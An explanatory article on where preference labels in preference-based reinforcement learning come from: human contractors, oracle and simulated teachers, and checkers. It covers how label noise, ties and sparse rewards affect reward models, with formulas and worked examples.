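# Where preference labels come from in preference-based reinforcement learning, and how each source fails

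## What a preference label is and how an agent learns from it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act, using judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores, but it replaces those scores with comparisons. Researchers have used it to teach simulated robots to walk, train programs to play video games and shape the answers of language models.

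The agent is the program that learns. At each time step it receives the state, which describes its situation, or an observation if it has access to only part of the state. It then picks an action, such as a torque for a robot's knee, and the environment, usually a simulator, moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and in current work the policy is a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward, a single number, after each action. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of these rewards over time, so the reward fully defines the task. A trajectory is a complete run, and a segment is a short sequence of states (or observations) and actions cut from a trajectory.

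### Why designers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Measuring success can also take special equipment, such as accelerometers to detect an opening door or thermal cameras to detect pouring (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021, *PEBBLE*). A reward given only for success is easier to write, but it often leaves the agent with too little to learn from.

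A person can recognise a backflip at a glance and still struggle to define one numerically. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the developers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The function multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of height, joint effort and backward motion. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. This is a single behaviour, judged by the people who built the method, so it is weak evidence of how often comparisons work better than a handwritten reward function.

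Two other ways to avoid writing a reward are to have a person demonstrate the task or score the behaviour directly. Demonstration works only if a person can perform the task, which is doubtful for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their absolute scores. They also note that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score. They therefore collected judgements on less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a second network, the reward model, to supply the reward for the rest.

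### The training loop

1. The agent acts under its current policy and the algorithm stores the resulting trajectories. An untrained agent mostly twitches, which gives a judge little to go on. Lee and colleagues therefore begin with a phase that has no task at all, in which the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. The algorithm cuts segments from the stored trajectories and chooses pairs of them. It can do so at random. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, though on some tasks this did worse than random choice.
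3. A label source judges each pair. The algorithm stores the two segments together with the judgement, which is the preference label.
4. The algorithm fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. The reward model takes a state and an action and returns a number.
5. The agent trains on those numbers with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as if the environment had supplied them.
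6. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

The reward model needs new labels throughout training because the agent keeps reaching situations that earlier labels don't cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score them, and played endless identical volleys. Updating the reward model during training means that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, and the scores on old experience become outdated. *PEBBLE* therefore rescores all of the agent's stored experience each time the reward model changes.

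### The possible answers

A preference label is a pair of numbers that divides one unit of preference between the first segment and the second. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, allow four answers:

| Answer | Label | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| The first segment is better | (1, 0) | The pair, with all the weight on the first |
| The second segment is better | (0, 1) | The pair, with all the weight on the second |
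| The two are equally good (a tie) | (0.5, 0.5) | The pair, with the weight split evenly |
| The two are incomparable | none | Nothing: the algorithm discards the pair |

"Tie" and "can't tell" are easy to confuse, but they affect training differently. A tie trains the reward model to give the two segments closer totals, while a pair marked "can't tell" is discarded and has no effect. The contractors for Christiano and colleagues had a button for each answer. They chose "tie" if both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they could not follow what was happening. Their written instructions for a task in which the agent balances a pendulum included a warning to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen.

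Notation varies by paper. *PrefO2O* (2026), a robot-learning method, writes 1, 0 and −1 for the first three answers. Neither notation records how strong a preference is, so a segment that is barely better and one that is vastly better get the same label, such as (1, 0).

### From labels to a reward

To learn from such labels, the algorithm needs a link between the reward model's numbers and the judge's choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of a segment $\sigma$. The model then gives the chance that a judge prefers the first segment as

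$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

When the two sums are equal, a person is equally likely to choose either option. As the gap widens, the chance that they choose the option with the larger sum approaches certainty. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. The formula assumes that people choose by summed reward. Another account is that they choose by regret, which is how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

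Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted chances match the labels. For a label $(y_1, y_2)$ the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which the algorithm adds up over all stored pairs and makes as small as it can:

$$L = -\left[\, y_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + y_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

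For example, a robot that is supposed to walk might produce two segments of three steps each. The reward model currently gives the steps of the first segment 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and those of the second 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3. The sums are 1.0 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that the judge prefers the first. If the judge does prefer it, the label is (1, 0) and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge prefers the second, the label is (0, 1) and the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. In that case the fitting procedure lowers the first sum and raises the second. The loss falls to 0.69 when both sums reach 0.6, and to 0.37 if the first reaches 0.2 and the second 1.0.

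The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted chance minus $y_1$, so in this example its size is 0.69 for the surprising label and only 0.31 for the expected one. A larger slope means a stronger push on the predicted rewards, and that push is equal for all three steps of a segment because only their sum appears in the formula. If the judge disliked only the second step of the first segment, the label doesn't record that, and the reward model can learn it only from other pairs in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

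### Offset, scale and careless answers

Many different rewards fit the same labels equally well. Adding 5 to the reward of every step in the example changes the sums to 16.0 and 15.2, but the gap is still 0.8 and every prediction stays the same, so the labels cannot determine the offset. If every run of the task has the same length, the offset doesn't change which policy is best, since all policies gain the same amount. If the agent can end a run early, a positive offset encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop. Christiano and colleagues removed runs of variable length from their tasks, but they did so because ending a run when the robot falls over already reveals part of the goal.

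Doubling every reward in the example leaves the order of the segments unchanged but raises the chance predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula from 69% to 83%. Even so, the labels cannot separate the size of the rewards from the reliability of the judge. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues multiply the summed rewards by a "rationality constant" β. The judge picks at random when β = 0 and stops making errors as β grows. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so a careful judge with mild preferences and a careless judge with strong ones can produce the same labels. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β requires a calibration task whose reward is already known. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that a model with Gaussian noise has a similar ambiguity, since multiplying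 the rewards and the noise by the same factor changes no prediction.

If the judge never errs, scaling up correctly ordered rewards always lowers the loss, so the data put no limit on their size. Designers therefore set the scale by hand. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games, mainly so that the reinforcement learning algorithms' usual settings would still work.

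People also make slips that don't depend on how close the two segments are, and the plain formula handles these badly. At a gap of 10, it puts the chance of the opposite answer at about 1 in 22,000, so one mistaken key press produces a loss of 10 and pushes the reward model with almost the full force of 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the predicted chance becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%. The loss on a single label then can't exceed 3.0, and at a gap of 10 the push from a mistaken label drops below 0.001. Answers that contradict a very large gap therefore have almost no effect on the reward model, which is appropriate if the answer is a slip but not if the reward model itself is badly mistaken. The 10% is the same for every judge and task,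 and *PEBBLE* uses the formula without it.

### Where the labels come from

The loop is the same whatever supplies the labels. People can provide them, or a program can compute them from the environment's own reward by adding up the rewards in each segment and preferring the one with the larger total. A language model can produce them from a set of written rules, an approach that Kaufmann and colleagues trace to work on language models in 2022, and a vision-language model can produce them by comparing images of the two segments. Labels can also come from a fixed rule, such as one that ranks an expert's demonstration above anything the agent has done. *SPLC* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, generates labels automatically from set evaluation criteria.

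Two papers independently introduced the idea of learning from comparisons in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag studied robot swarms, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward a single robot should receive. They proposed that an expert rank the robot's complete demonstrations, but in their experiments a program stood in for the expert. In a maze task, the program preferred the policy that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and it declared a tie if the difference was under 50 distance units or 50 time steps. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Weiwei Cheng and colleagues ranked the actions available in a state by trying each one and then running the policy to the end. This ranking required a known reward.

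Two papers from 2012 also used a program in place of the human expert. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration, and it emulated the expert "for the sake of reproducibility". *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced whole demonstrations with short segments, mostly ten steps long, that started from the same state. Its program compared the segments with a hand-designed target policy and favoured, with some noise, the one closer to what that policy would have done. All of these papers except Cheng's justified the method by what a human expert can judge, but tested it on answers a program computed.

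Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, who each read a short description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. The clips were one to two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds. Each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano's group estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times the human time, because clips are much quicker to judge than whole runs. They also ran the same tasks with labels computed from the environment's reward.

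### The same scheme in language models

Training a language model on preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, follows the same loop. The language model is the policy, and a judge compares two responses to the same prompt instead of two segments. The developers fit a reward model to the labels and then train the language model against it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this procedure the standard approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the reward model as typically a pretrained language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. The reward model scores the whole response at once, so the Bradley-Terry formula no longer sums over steps but is otherwise unchanged.

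The two settings also differ in where the compared items begin. Two responses to one prompt have a common starting point, like the segments in Wilson's experiments. The clips that Christiano's contractors saw generally began in different states, so one could look better merely because the agent was already in a better position, and contractors judging the Atari games were told to disregard how it had got there. But when judges compare only answers to the same prompt, the offset can differ between prompts without changing any prediction, so the labels alone don't guarantee that a score of 2 on one prompt means the same as a score of 2 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general rule that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons.

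## Labels computed from the environment's reward

To test a preference-based method, researchers usually take a task that already has a reward function, hide the reward from the agent and have a program use it to answer the agent's queries. The simplest such program is the oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher partial return, or summed environment reward:

$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^1, a_t^1) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^2, a_t^2) \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

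Here $r$ is the environment reward and $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. This version, from *B-Pref*, counts an exact tie as a win for the second segment. The oracle of Christiano and colleagues labeled ties "equal" instead. Ties were fairly common in Atari games because both clips could earn zero reward.

The agent could learn from the hidden reward directly, so the comparisons serve only to test the method. A program labels them instantly and for free. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used up to 80,000 labels in a single training run and repeated each run ten times. At the pace of the contractors that Christiano and colleagues hired, a person would need 67 to 111 hours to supply 80,000 labels.

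Researchers can also score the agent by how much of the hidden reward it collects, although this tests only how well the agent recovered the reward used to label its data. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the agent trained on comparisons by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a "normalised return" of 1 means that the two did equally well. For robot-arm tasks, they report the success rate instead.

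Computing labels from the environment's reward is still normal practice. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic preferences from a hidden reward as standard for controlled evaluation. *LEMUR* (2026) extends the idea to conflicting goals, using scripted teachers that each compute preferences from a different component of the reward.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

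People make mistakes, and the oracle doesn't. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a program, SimTeacher, that can imitate several human failings. It handles each pair in four steps:

1. If the higher of the two partial returns is below a skip threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. If the two partial returns differ by less than an equal threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program declares a tie.
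3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with the probability given below.
4. It then reverses its answer with probability ε, to imitate a slip of the finger.

The probability in the third step is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rationality constant β and a discount γ:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G^1 - G^2)}}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

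The discount makes the program's labels depend mainly on rewards near the end of each segment. With γ = 0.9, the last step counts in full, the step ten places earlier counts for 35%, and the first step of a 50-step segment counts for less than 1%.

Reward scales differ between environments, so a fixed threshold would not work everywhere. Lee and colleagues set each threshold to 10% of the current agent's average total reward over a segment of that length, so the thresholds rise as the agent improves.

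The benchmark's six teachers are the oracle and five others that each change one of its settings. If a walking robot's runs last 1,000 steps and currently earn 600 on average, the thresholds for 50-step segments are 0.1 × 50/1,000 × 600 = 3. Suppose that in the first segment the robot earns 0.1 on each of the first 25 steps, then stumbles and earns nothing. In the second, it earns nothing for 30 steps and then 0.1 on each of the last 20. The partial returns are 2.5 and 2.0.

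| Teacher | Setting | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, no errors or thresholds | 2.5 > 2.0 | First |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Gap of 0.5 | First with 62% probability |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | 2.5 > 2.0, then a possible flip | First with 90% probability |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ = 3 | 2.5 < 3 | None: pair discarded |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ = 3 | 0.5 < 3 | Tie |
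| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | 0.07 < 0.88 | Second |

So a single pair of segments can produce all four possible answers. The Stoc teacher's answer also depends on the scale of the reward, because β multiplies the reward. If the designers had made every reward ten times larger, this teacher would choose the first segment 99% of the time.

### What agents learn from correct labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated-robot tasks with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels, and averaged five runs of each. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the ones trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

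Atari games were harder. With 3,300 oracle labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the oracle had few examples of good behaviour to label as better.

Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on each segment's exact total reward instead of comparisons. These totals contain strictly more information than comparisons, but training on them worked much worse on the robot tasks. They attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

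In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE, which uses the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC, on three simulated walking and running tasks. With 1,400 oracle labels, its average return over ten runs matched that of SAC trained on the true reward. Their updated version of Christiano's method, which used PPO instead, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark. Robot-arm tasks take many more labels, and *B-Pref* allows 10,000 or 20,000 for them compared with at most 2,000 for walking.

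Newer methods often face a harder problem because they learn from fixed recordings and can't try anything new. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with a scripted teacher scored an average of 78.6 over seven datasets, against 75.5 with human labels. One two-legged robot scored 108.1 when the recordings included expert behaviour and 66.3 when they came from a partly trained agent, so accurate labels did not make up for weaker recordings. Dong and colleagues train a single model on many tasks and then give it a few comparisons from a new task, where it performs about as well as similar models that are given the rewards.

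An agent can fail at a task even when its labels are error-free and it can practise. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE with an oracle teacher learned to press a button every time but succeeded at hammering a nail only 37% of the time, with large differences between runs.

### How the task can leak in without labels

An agent that never sees the reward can still learn the goal from how the environment works. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over. Suppose an untrained reward model gives every step a reward of 1. A robot that falls after 40 steps collects a total of 40, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. The agent would learn to balance before anyone had labelled any pairs, and the experimenters might mistakenly credit the labels.

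To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings in the robot tasks with a penalty in the hidden reward, so the agent could learn to stay upright only from labels that reflected the penalty. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when the game ended. They also hid the on-screen score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro, because the reward model could have learned the reward directly from these displays.

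The algorithm's settings can also leak information about the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used settings that already worked well for ordinary reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues optimised theirs separately for each environment. Choosing settings by the final score requires the true reward, which would be unavailable on a real task without a reward function. Neither paper measures how much of the agents' success depends on this.

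### Random mistakes

Both algorithms in *B-Pref* did fairly well when the labels were correct. On a hard four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle. Both algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, and softening every label slightly, from 1 to 0.95, barely helped.

Cheng and colleagues measured the damage at a higher error rate and proposed RIME, a remedy built on PEBBLE. The table gives their average results. Walker and Quadruped are walking tasks scored by return, and the other two are robot-arm tasks scored by success rate.

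| Task | PEBBLE, no errors | PEBBLE, 30% errors | RIME, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 431 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 125 | 301 |
| Button Press | 100% | 22% | 80% |
| Hammer | 37% | 9% | 59% |

In theory, random flips should do limited harm. If a program flips each correct label with probability ε, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − ε. The reward gap between the two segments is then log 9, or 2.2, at 10% errors, and only 0.4 at 40%. The better segment still gets the higher total at any error rate below half, but the signal weakens, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compared with 10% errors, 30% errors require about four times as many labels and 40% errors about sixteen times as many.

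Experiments with very large datasets support this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the predicted scaling curve, though slightly less closely. Robot experiments rarely have so many labels, and the agent keeps producing new behaviour that the old labels don't cover. When Cheng and colleagues kept the error rate at 30% and doubled the labels from 10,000 to 20,000, RIME's success at Button Press rose from 39% to 80%.

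If the error rate is known, a designer can correct for it in the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\, L(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. Its denominator shrinks as errors become more common, which magnifies the random variation, and reaches zero at an error rate of 50%, where the labels contain no information. The correction also assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong.

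RIME looks for suspicious labels without needing to know the error rate. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that still has a high loss after some training is more likely to be wrong. RIME trains on pairs whose loss is below a moving threshold, which is looser early in training and when losses fluctuate. It reverses any label that the reward model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, and ignores the pairs in between. This filtering depends on the quality of the reward model, so RIME first trains the model to predict PEBBLE's exploration bonus.

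A single model can also become confident in its own errors. To counter this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy et al., 2025) trains three reward models in a ring, where each passes the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss to the next. It also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. Much of this success came from the demonstrations. On Button Press, the three models succeeded about 40% of the time without demonstrations and about 90% with one.

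### Mistakes that depend on the segments

RIME and TREND were both developed against uniform flips, in which every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. People are more likely to mislabel some pairs than others, for instance when two segments look alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces the constant error rate with a function $N(\sigma^1, \sigma^2)$, the probability of a wrong label for that pair. It tests several such functions at overall error rates of 10% to 40%. One puts the errors on similar segments, another on segments with unusually large torques or movements, and a third on pairs for which the reward model predicts nearly equal total rewards.

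Errors of this kind can be worse than uniform flips because they don't cancel out. With uniform flips, most labels on any type of pair are still correct. If all the errors fall on one type of pair, most labels there may be wrong, and collecting more of them then reinforces the wrong order in the reward model. Filters based on loss also work poorly on the third kind of error. When the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, right and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69, so a filter can't use the loss to separate them.

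The results are less tidy than this argument suggests. The table shows the average final return of agents trained with RIME at 30% errors.

| Task | Uniform flips | Similar segments | Large torques or movements | Reward model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 1,306 | 3,477 | 865 |

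Errors on uncertain pairs did the most damage on three of the four tasks, but uniform flips did the most on Walker. Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar segments matter little because such segments should get similar rewards. This explanation fits the results on Walker but not on Button Press, where these errors cut the return by more than half.

Across all the error functions on the three walking and running tasks, the average return was lower than with uniform flips in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. These counts should be read with caution because each average comes from only five runs and the spread between runs is often larger than the difference between the averages. For one function, the experimenters also tried several versions and reported the best-performing noise setting for each task.

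Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that do nothing about wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of cases on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. With four methods, the average method would come first 25% of the time, so RIME's filter still seems to help on Walker and Quadruped. On Cheetah it may do more harm than good.

Simulated errors are therefore useful for finding a method's weaknesses, but an error rate alone is weak evidence of how well the method will handle people's labels. Cheng and colleagues themselves call for error models closer to human behaviour. Five students without robotics training disagreed with an expert's backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, but that figure doesn't show which pairs they found hard. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicting labels without sorting them into right and wrong. It trains several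 reward models and combines them differently for each trajectory, so that those labels don't all influence the same model. The paper reports more reliable agents than strong single-model methods produce.

### Preference pairs from a checker

Language-model developers also compute preference labels, often with a checker, a program that tests whether an answer is correct. For a maths problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the model writes several answers to each problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and the best and worst become a preference pair for DPO. This is the same rule the oracle uses, except that each answer gets a single score of 1 or 0 instead of a sum of rewards over steps.

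*Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies the idea to models that complete tasks by using software tools. It builds each pair as follows:

1. At some point in a task, the conversation splits into several branches, each starting with a different next turn by the model.
2. Each branch continues to the end of the task. The system first checks that the branch ran properly and that its tool calls worked.
3. A checker written for that task tests a list of requirements $v_1, \dots, v_J$, such as whether the final state is correct and whether the model followed the rules. The branch scores 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise:

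$$r = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{I}[v_j = 1]$$

4. The system removes duplicate turns and keeps at most one pair from each split, consisting of a branch that scored 1 and a branch that scored 0.
5. The two turns at which the branches parted become the preferred and rejected responses.

If every branch succeeds or every branch fails, the split produces no preference pair. A branch that meets nine of ten requirements scores the same as one that meets none, so the data never show that the first was better.

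The label for a turn also depends on everything that happened after it. Suppose a good turn leads to success 70% of the time and a worse one 40% of the time, and each is continued once. Only the good turn succeeds in 42% of cases, and only the worse one in 12%. Among pairs with exactly one success, about 22% therefore favour the worse turn, even though the checker made no mistake. As with the Stoc teacher, such errors are most common when the two options are nearly equal.

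*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses partial success to compare responses. One response is preferred to another if it does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. For example, a response that meets nine requirements beats one that meets only eight of the same nine. If each response meets a requirement that the other misses, neither is preferred, so the requirements don't need weights.

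Developers who have a checker don't need preference pairs, because they can use its verdict directly as the reward without fitting a reward model (*STAIF*, 2026). *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares the two options on maths problems. DPO on pairs from the checker performed about as well as GRPO, which trains on the scores directly, provided that the model kept generating new answers during training. DPO did significantly worse when it trained only on pairs collected at the start.

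## Ties, near-ties and lost magnitudes

A judge may fail to name a winner for several reasons, and the stored labels often don't show which one applied. Five cases are easy to confuse, but they put different things in the data:

| Case | What happens | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal returns | The rewards in the two segments add up to the same number | A tie or an arbitrary winner, depending on the program |
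| Returns within a threshold | The returns differ by less than a cut-off that the designer chose | A tie |
| Incomparable segments | The label source finds no basis for a comparison, for example because neither segment shows the desired behaviour | Nothing |
| A judge who cannot tell | One segment may be better, but the judge can't see which | A tie, a guess or nothing, depending on the answers on offer |
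| A judge forced to choose | The judge has no preference, but the only answers are "first" and "second" | An arbitrary winner |

Two short clips of Pong in which nobody scores both have a return of zero, so an oracle that allows ties marks them as equal. A person might still prefer the clip in which the paddle follows the ball, or might be unable to follow the action. If the only buttons are "left" and "right", a person with no preference still has to press one, and the data then record a preference that the person does not have.

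### How sparse rewards produce ties

Exact ties are rare with a dense reward, because two sums of many different numbers seldom match. With a sparse reward, they can make up most of the data. Suppose that 5% of clips contain one reward, always of the same size, and the other 95% contain none. A random pair ties if neither clip contains the reward or if both do:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

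About 90.5% of random pairs tie, so 500 queries yield only about 48 strict preferences. In nearly all of the 452 ties, neither clip contains a reward. Collecting 500 strict preferences would take about 5,300 queries. At three to five seconds per comparison, that is four to seven hours of a person's time, compared with 25 to 42 minutes for 500 queries.

If a fraction $p$ of clips contain the reward, a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs yield a strict preference. When $p$ is 1%, 500 queries yield about ten strict preferences. The share is highest when half of all clips contain the reward, and even then only half of the pairs yield one.

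Longer clips reduce the problem. If the clips in this example are 25 steps long, a single step has a 0.2% chance of containing the reward, and 500 comparisons of single steps would yield about two strict preferences. But a label on a long clip doesn't show which of its steps mattered.

In a footnote about the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues write that ties between clips with zero reward never made up a large majority of the data, because they compared clips rather than single states. They add that ties still give the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common", but they offer no experiment to support this.

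A simple calculation supports it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the 5% example, an answer of "first", "second" or "tie" carries 0.55 bits on average. If the algorithm discards ties, the remaining preferences supply only 0.095 bits per query, so most of the information is in which pairs tie and which don't. When only 1% of clips contain the reward, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.16 bits because the answer is nearly always "tie" and therefore predictable. These figures are upper limits, and a reward model may learn much less from each answer.

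### What a tie does to the reward model

Write $d$ for the difference between the reward model's totals for the two segments, $R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)$, and sigmoid$(d)$ for $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is the Bradley-Terry chance that the first segment wins. With the label (0.5, 0.5), the cross-entropy loss and its slope are

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \text{sigmoid}(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \text{sigmoid}(-d), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{dd} = \text{sigmoid}(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

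The slope is positive when the first total is higher and negative when the second is. Training moves against the slope, so a tie always pulls the two totals together. For the walking robot with predicted totals of 1.0 and 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the pull is 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19. A strict label on the same pair would give a push of 0.31 if it favored the first and 0.69 if it favored the second. The pull of a tie never exceeds 0.5, and it disappears once the totals match.

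Labelling a pair as a tie is useful when the two clips look different. If one clip shows a character climbing a ladder, the other shows it jumping over a skull, and neither earns any reward, a tie trains the reward model to ignore that difference. But if almost every pair is a tie, a reward model can fit almost all of the data by giving every clip the same total reward, which leaves an agent trained on it with nothing to optimize.

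A tie also adds to the loss however good the model is. $L_{\text{tie}}$ is lowest at $d = 0$, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693. If a fraction $f$ of the pairs are ties, the average loss is therefore at least $f \log 2$. In the 5% example this minimum is 0.627. A model that rates all clips equally has a loss of 0.693, only 0.066 higher than a perfect model's. Someone watching the loss during training could easily miss the difference.

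Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, plotted the loss against this floor for nine games. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so many pairs of clips earned nothing and the floor was high. The loss stayed fairly close to the floor in these two games and in BeamRider and Breakout. It was 50% to 100% above the floor in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times the floor in Enduro.

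A loss near the floor didn't mean that the labels were enough to learn the game. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, agents made no progress from preferences alone and also needed human demonstrations. In Enduro, which had the worst fit, the agents played better than the human expert. Part of Enduro's poor fit may come from the way the floor is defined. Ibarz and colleagues assumed, as Christiano's group did, that 10% of answers are random. Under that assumption, the loss on a strict label can't fall below 0.05, but the floor counts it as zero. If 5% of pairs were ties, the floor would be 0.035, while the lowest achievable loss would be 0.083.

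When strict preferences are scarce, labeling mistakes also do more damage. If a judge wrongly names a winner in 5% of the 452 ties, that adds about 23 false preferences to the 48 real ones. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues found that error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Keeping, dropping or breaking ties

A designer can keep ties as (0.5, 0.5), drop them or break them by naming a winner. For the 500 queries above, the results would be:

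| Rule | What the reward model trains on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 48 strict preferences and 452 ties | Ties outnumber preferences and flatten the reward |
| Drop | 48 strict preferences | Nothing trains the model to rate worthless clips equally |
| Break | 500 strict preferences, of which 452 are arbitrary | The model memorises differences that don't exist |

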